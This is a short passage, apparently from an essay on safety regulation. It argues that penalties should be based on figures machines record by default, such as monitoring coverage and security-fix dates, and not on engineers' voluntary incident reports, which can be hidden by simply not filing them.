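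The objection is strongest where a record exists only because someone chose to write it down. An engineer can hide a near-miss by not reporting it, whereas hiding pollution from an automatic air monitor requires tampering with the monitor. Companies and regulators should therefore base penalties on figures that machines record by default, such as monitoring coverage and the dates of security fixes, and not on engineers' voluntary accounts.
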